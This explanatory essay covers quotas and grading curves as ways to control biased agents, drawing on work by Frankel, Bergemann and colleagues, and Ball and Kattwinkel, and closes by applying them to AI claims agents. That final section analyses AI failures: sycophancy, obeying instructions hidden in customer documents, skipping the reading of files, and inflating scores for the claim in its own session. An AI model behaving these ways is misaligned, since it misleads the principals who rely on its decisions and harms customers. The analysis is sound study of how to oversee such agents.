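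A strict grading curve removes a teacher's reason to cheat. The teacher ranks the students, and the school gives the top 10% an A, the next 15% an A−, and so on. England's exams regulator used a ranking scheme of this kind in 2020. Whatever her bias, the teacher can't gain by ranking a weaker student above a stronger one, so any teacher acts as if she shared the school's goals. Frankel calls this *aligned delegation*.

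More freedom would let a fair teacher give more A's to an unusually good class. But if teachers could choose between a normal curve and a generous one, a teacher who cares mainly about giving high grades would choose the generous one every year, however good or bad the class. Frankel proves that any scheme more flexible than a fixed curve has this weakness if the school can't rule out teachers with extreme preferences. Under any such scheme, some possible teacher would always give nearly the same mix of grades, and a fixed curve would do at least as well with her.

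The more the school knows about the teacher, the more freedom it can allow. If the teacher's only bias is to raise or lower every grade by the same amount, the school only needs to fix the class average, for example at 3.0. In an example where students' ability is spread evenly, a curve for N students achieves (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the possible benefit from the teacher's knowledge, and a fixed average achieves (N − 1)/N. With two students, the curve achieves 33% and the fixed average achieves 50%. With 30 students, the figures are 94% and 97%. But a fixed average fails if the teacher has a different bias, such as a preference for giving everyone a B.

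Quotas also work less well when cases arrive one at a time. With three cases, the benefit in Frankel's example falls from 50% to 30.5%, because the agent must decide each case before seeing later ones. The principal and agent can also start to disagree. If the agent must approve exactly one of two claims and the first is borderline, the insurer would rather wait, because it thinks a borderline claim is almost as bad as an invalid one. The agent thinks it is almost as good as a valid one and approves it immediately. They would agree on which claim was better if both were available.

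A bias toward approval in general doesn't cause this disagreement, because the total bonus is the same whatever order the claims arrive in. The insurer could avoid the disagreement with other agents by having them rank a whole month's claims before deciding any, but customers would wait longer for an answer.

### When the agent chooses what to investigate

An agent can also influence a decision by choosing how much to find out. In the model of Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, the principal announces how it will turn evidence into decisions, and the agent then chooses an investigation. The agent's utility is

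v(a, ω) = u(a, ω) + v_B(a)

where u is the principal's utility from action a when the facts are ω. The bias v_B depends only on the action. If a quota fixes the share of each action at q(a), the agent's average bonus is

Σₐ q(a) v_B(a)

This stays the same however the agent investigates. The agent therefore chooses the investigation that is best for the principal.

In the insurance example, an insurer with no evidence about a claim would approve it, because 75% of claims are valid. An agent that likes approvals can exploit this by investigating nothing, and the insurer will approve all 10,000 claims. Under a 75% quota, the agent gets 7,500 approvals whether it investigates or not. If it doesn't investigate, 3,750 of the decisions will be wrong on average, while a thorough investigation can avoid every mistake. Even a slight concern for the insurer's interests is therefore enough to make the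 agent investigate.

The principal in this model knows neither the agent's bias nor what evidence the agent could produce. Bergemann and colleagues judge a decision rule by its *regret*, the difference between the principal's result and the best result it could have achieved if it had known both. They compare three kinds of rule:

- If the principal always makes the decision that the evidence favors, its worst-case regret equals the entire value of full information, because the agent may reveal nothing.
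- If the principal punishes poor investigations, it can get the best possible result, but only if it knows what the agent is able to find out. Otherwise it may punish an agent that did its best.
- A suitable quota has the lowest worst-case regret of any rule.

A rule that compromises between following the evidence and fixing the shares still lets the shares depend on the investigation, so an agent with a strong enough bias will choose a worse investigation to get the shares it prefers. Asking the agent about its bias and options doesn't help, because the best rule sets the same quota whatever the agent reports.

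The best quota can differ from the right approval rate. In the insurance example, where wrong approvals and wrong denials are equally bad, the right rate is 75%, but the paper's formulas give a quota of about 83% if the agent may turn out to have no evidence. The quota is higher because approving is the better guess when there is no evidence. An insurer that considered only its worst possible result, as Frankel's school does, would approve every claim.

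### Agents that prefer the wrong cases

A quota can fail when the agent is biased toward particular cases. Suppose 40% of customers leave reviews, and the agent gets a three-point bonus only for approving their claims. Approving an invalid claim from a reviewer is then worth two points to the agent, while approving a valid claim from anyone else is worth one. The agent fills its quota with all 4,000 claims from reviewers and 3,500 valid claims from other customers. It approves 1,000 invalid claims and denies 1,000 valid ones, so 20% of its decisions are wrong. If the bonus were less than two points, the agent would still prefer any valid claim to any invalid one, and the quota would work.

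Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, studies this problem in hiring. The firm has already fixed the number of people to hire, but the manager who interviews applicants favors those she finds friendly. Frankel proposes that the firm use information it can see for itself, such as a test score, and set a separate acceptance rate for each score. The rate should rise more steeply with the score if the manager is more biased or less well informed. In his main example, the firm can achieve the same result by requiring a minimum average score among the people she hires.

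An insurer could similarly set separate quotas for claims with different fraud scores, provided the agent doesn't control the scores. This limits the bias but doesn't remove it. If a good applicant and a mediocre but friendly one have the same test result and the manager likes them equally, no contract of this kind can make her treat them differently.

An agent can also rank cases differently from its principal without wanting to favor anyone. Frankel describes a manager who is good at judging social skills and gives them more weight than the firm does, perhaps because she believes her interviews reveal more than the firm thinks. A claims agent might mistake tidy paperwork for proof that a claim is valid, and a quota would not correct this mistake. If an agent prefers invalid claims, perhaps because it is helping a fraudster, it can reach the maximum error rate of 50% while filling the quota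 exactly.

### Wrong quotas and small batches

Ball and Kattwinkel ask what happens to a grading curve if most of the class deserves an A. They raise the same question about doctors, since regulators in the United States identify and punish those who prescribe opioids to an unusually large share of their patients. This policy forces a doctor who prescribes too freely to choose which patients need the drugs most, but it also restricts a doctor whose patients really do need them.

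With two possible decisions, a quota that is one percentage point off causes one wrong decision in every 100 cases. With more possible decisions, one mismatch can cause several errors, which Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". Suppose a doctor prescribes mild, medium and strong painkillers, and the quota has one too few mild prescriptions and one too many strong ones. The doctor may give a medium drug to a patient who needs a mild one, and then have to give a strong drug to a patient who needs a medium one. Ball and Kattwinkel show that if a quota for three drugs underestimates the need for one of them by a percentage point, fewer than 2% of patients will get the wrong drug.

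Even the right quota forces errors, because the number of valid claims varies by chance. Suppose each claim is valid with a probability of 75% and the agent knows exactly which ones are valid. In a batch of 20 claims, exactly 15 will be valid only about a fifth of the time. If 17 are valid, a strict quota makes the agent deny two of them, and if 13 are valid, it has to approve two invalid ones. For n claims with a right approval rate of p, the average number of forced errors is about

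√(2np(1 − p)/π)

| Claims in the batch | Average forced errors | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 35 | 0.35% |

Controlling a biased agent is well worth 35 errors among the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims. A tolerance of two points would avoid nearly all of these errors, but it would let the agent with the two-point bonus approve about 200 invalid claims. An unbiased agent would make no errors without a quota, so the insurer would be better off not imposing one.

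Small batches also limit how many separate quotas the insurer can use. If it divides the 10,000 claims into 50 equal groups with a quota for each, and on average 75% of the claims in each group are valid, the forced errors rise from 35 to about 240. With 500 groups of 20 claims, they rise to about 760. Separate quotas make it harder for the agent to favor certain customers, but once the groups are small enough, the quotas cause more errors than they prevent.

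Ball and Kattwinkel calculate that a doctor who must divide three drugs among 200 patients according to a quota will give the wrong drug to at most 10% of them on average. They also prove that no scheme without payments can improve on the general guarantee behind this figure.

### Which failures of AI agents fit the theory

Bergemann and colleagues apply their result to AI agents. They argue that training on human feedback can bias a model toward agreeable, confident or approving answers, and that users rarely know how strong the bias is. They suggest quotas such as approving 5% of flagged transactions and recommending surgery in 30% of borderline cases. They call a quota "the optimal alignment policy" for the kind of uncertainty in their model. The paper contains no experiments with AI systems.

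This argument covers only biases that affect how often the agent gives each answer. It doesn't cover an incentive to misreport that is stronger in some cases than in others. If the agent could have any preferences at all, the best rule is still a quota, but one chosen for the least informative evidence the agent might provide. If that evidence could be worthless, the insurer should approve every claim and no longer needs the agent.

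The table applies this distinction to some ways in which a claims agent could fail.

| Failure | Does the bias depend only on the decision? | Likely result under an exact quota |
|---|---|---|
| Approves too readily to please customers in general | Yes | Approves the most deserving claims |
| Denies too readily out of caution | Yes | Approves the most deserving claims |
| Gives in to customers who argue | No | Favors the most insistent customers |
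| Follows instructions hidden in a customer's documents | No | Approves the claims that contain them |
| Misjudges which claims are valid | No | Fills the quota with the wrong claims |
| Avoids the work of reading files | No | Chooses claims almost at random |

A quota can prevent some forms of sycophancy, an agent's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but not others. Bergemann and colleagues use sycophancy as a leading example of a bias that fits their model, which is reasonable if every customer wants an approval and the agent is equally inclined to please them all. But a sycophantic agent responds to the person it is talking to, so even under a quota it may favor customers who complain or flatter it.

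A language model may also fail to weigh claims against each other, as the theory assumes it will. The insurer can instead have the agent score every claim and use ordinary code to approve the 7,500 with the highest scores. If training has raised every score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, so the bias doesn't affect which claims are approved, and the agent doesn't need to think strategically.

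However, the theorems describe an agent that cares about the total over all its decisions, whereas the insurer's agent handles each claim in a separate session. If the agent in each session tries to get its own claim approved, it will give that claim the highest possible score. The insurer will then have 10,000 identical scores and no way to tell which claims deserve approval.
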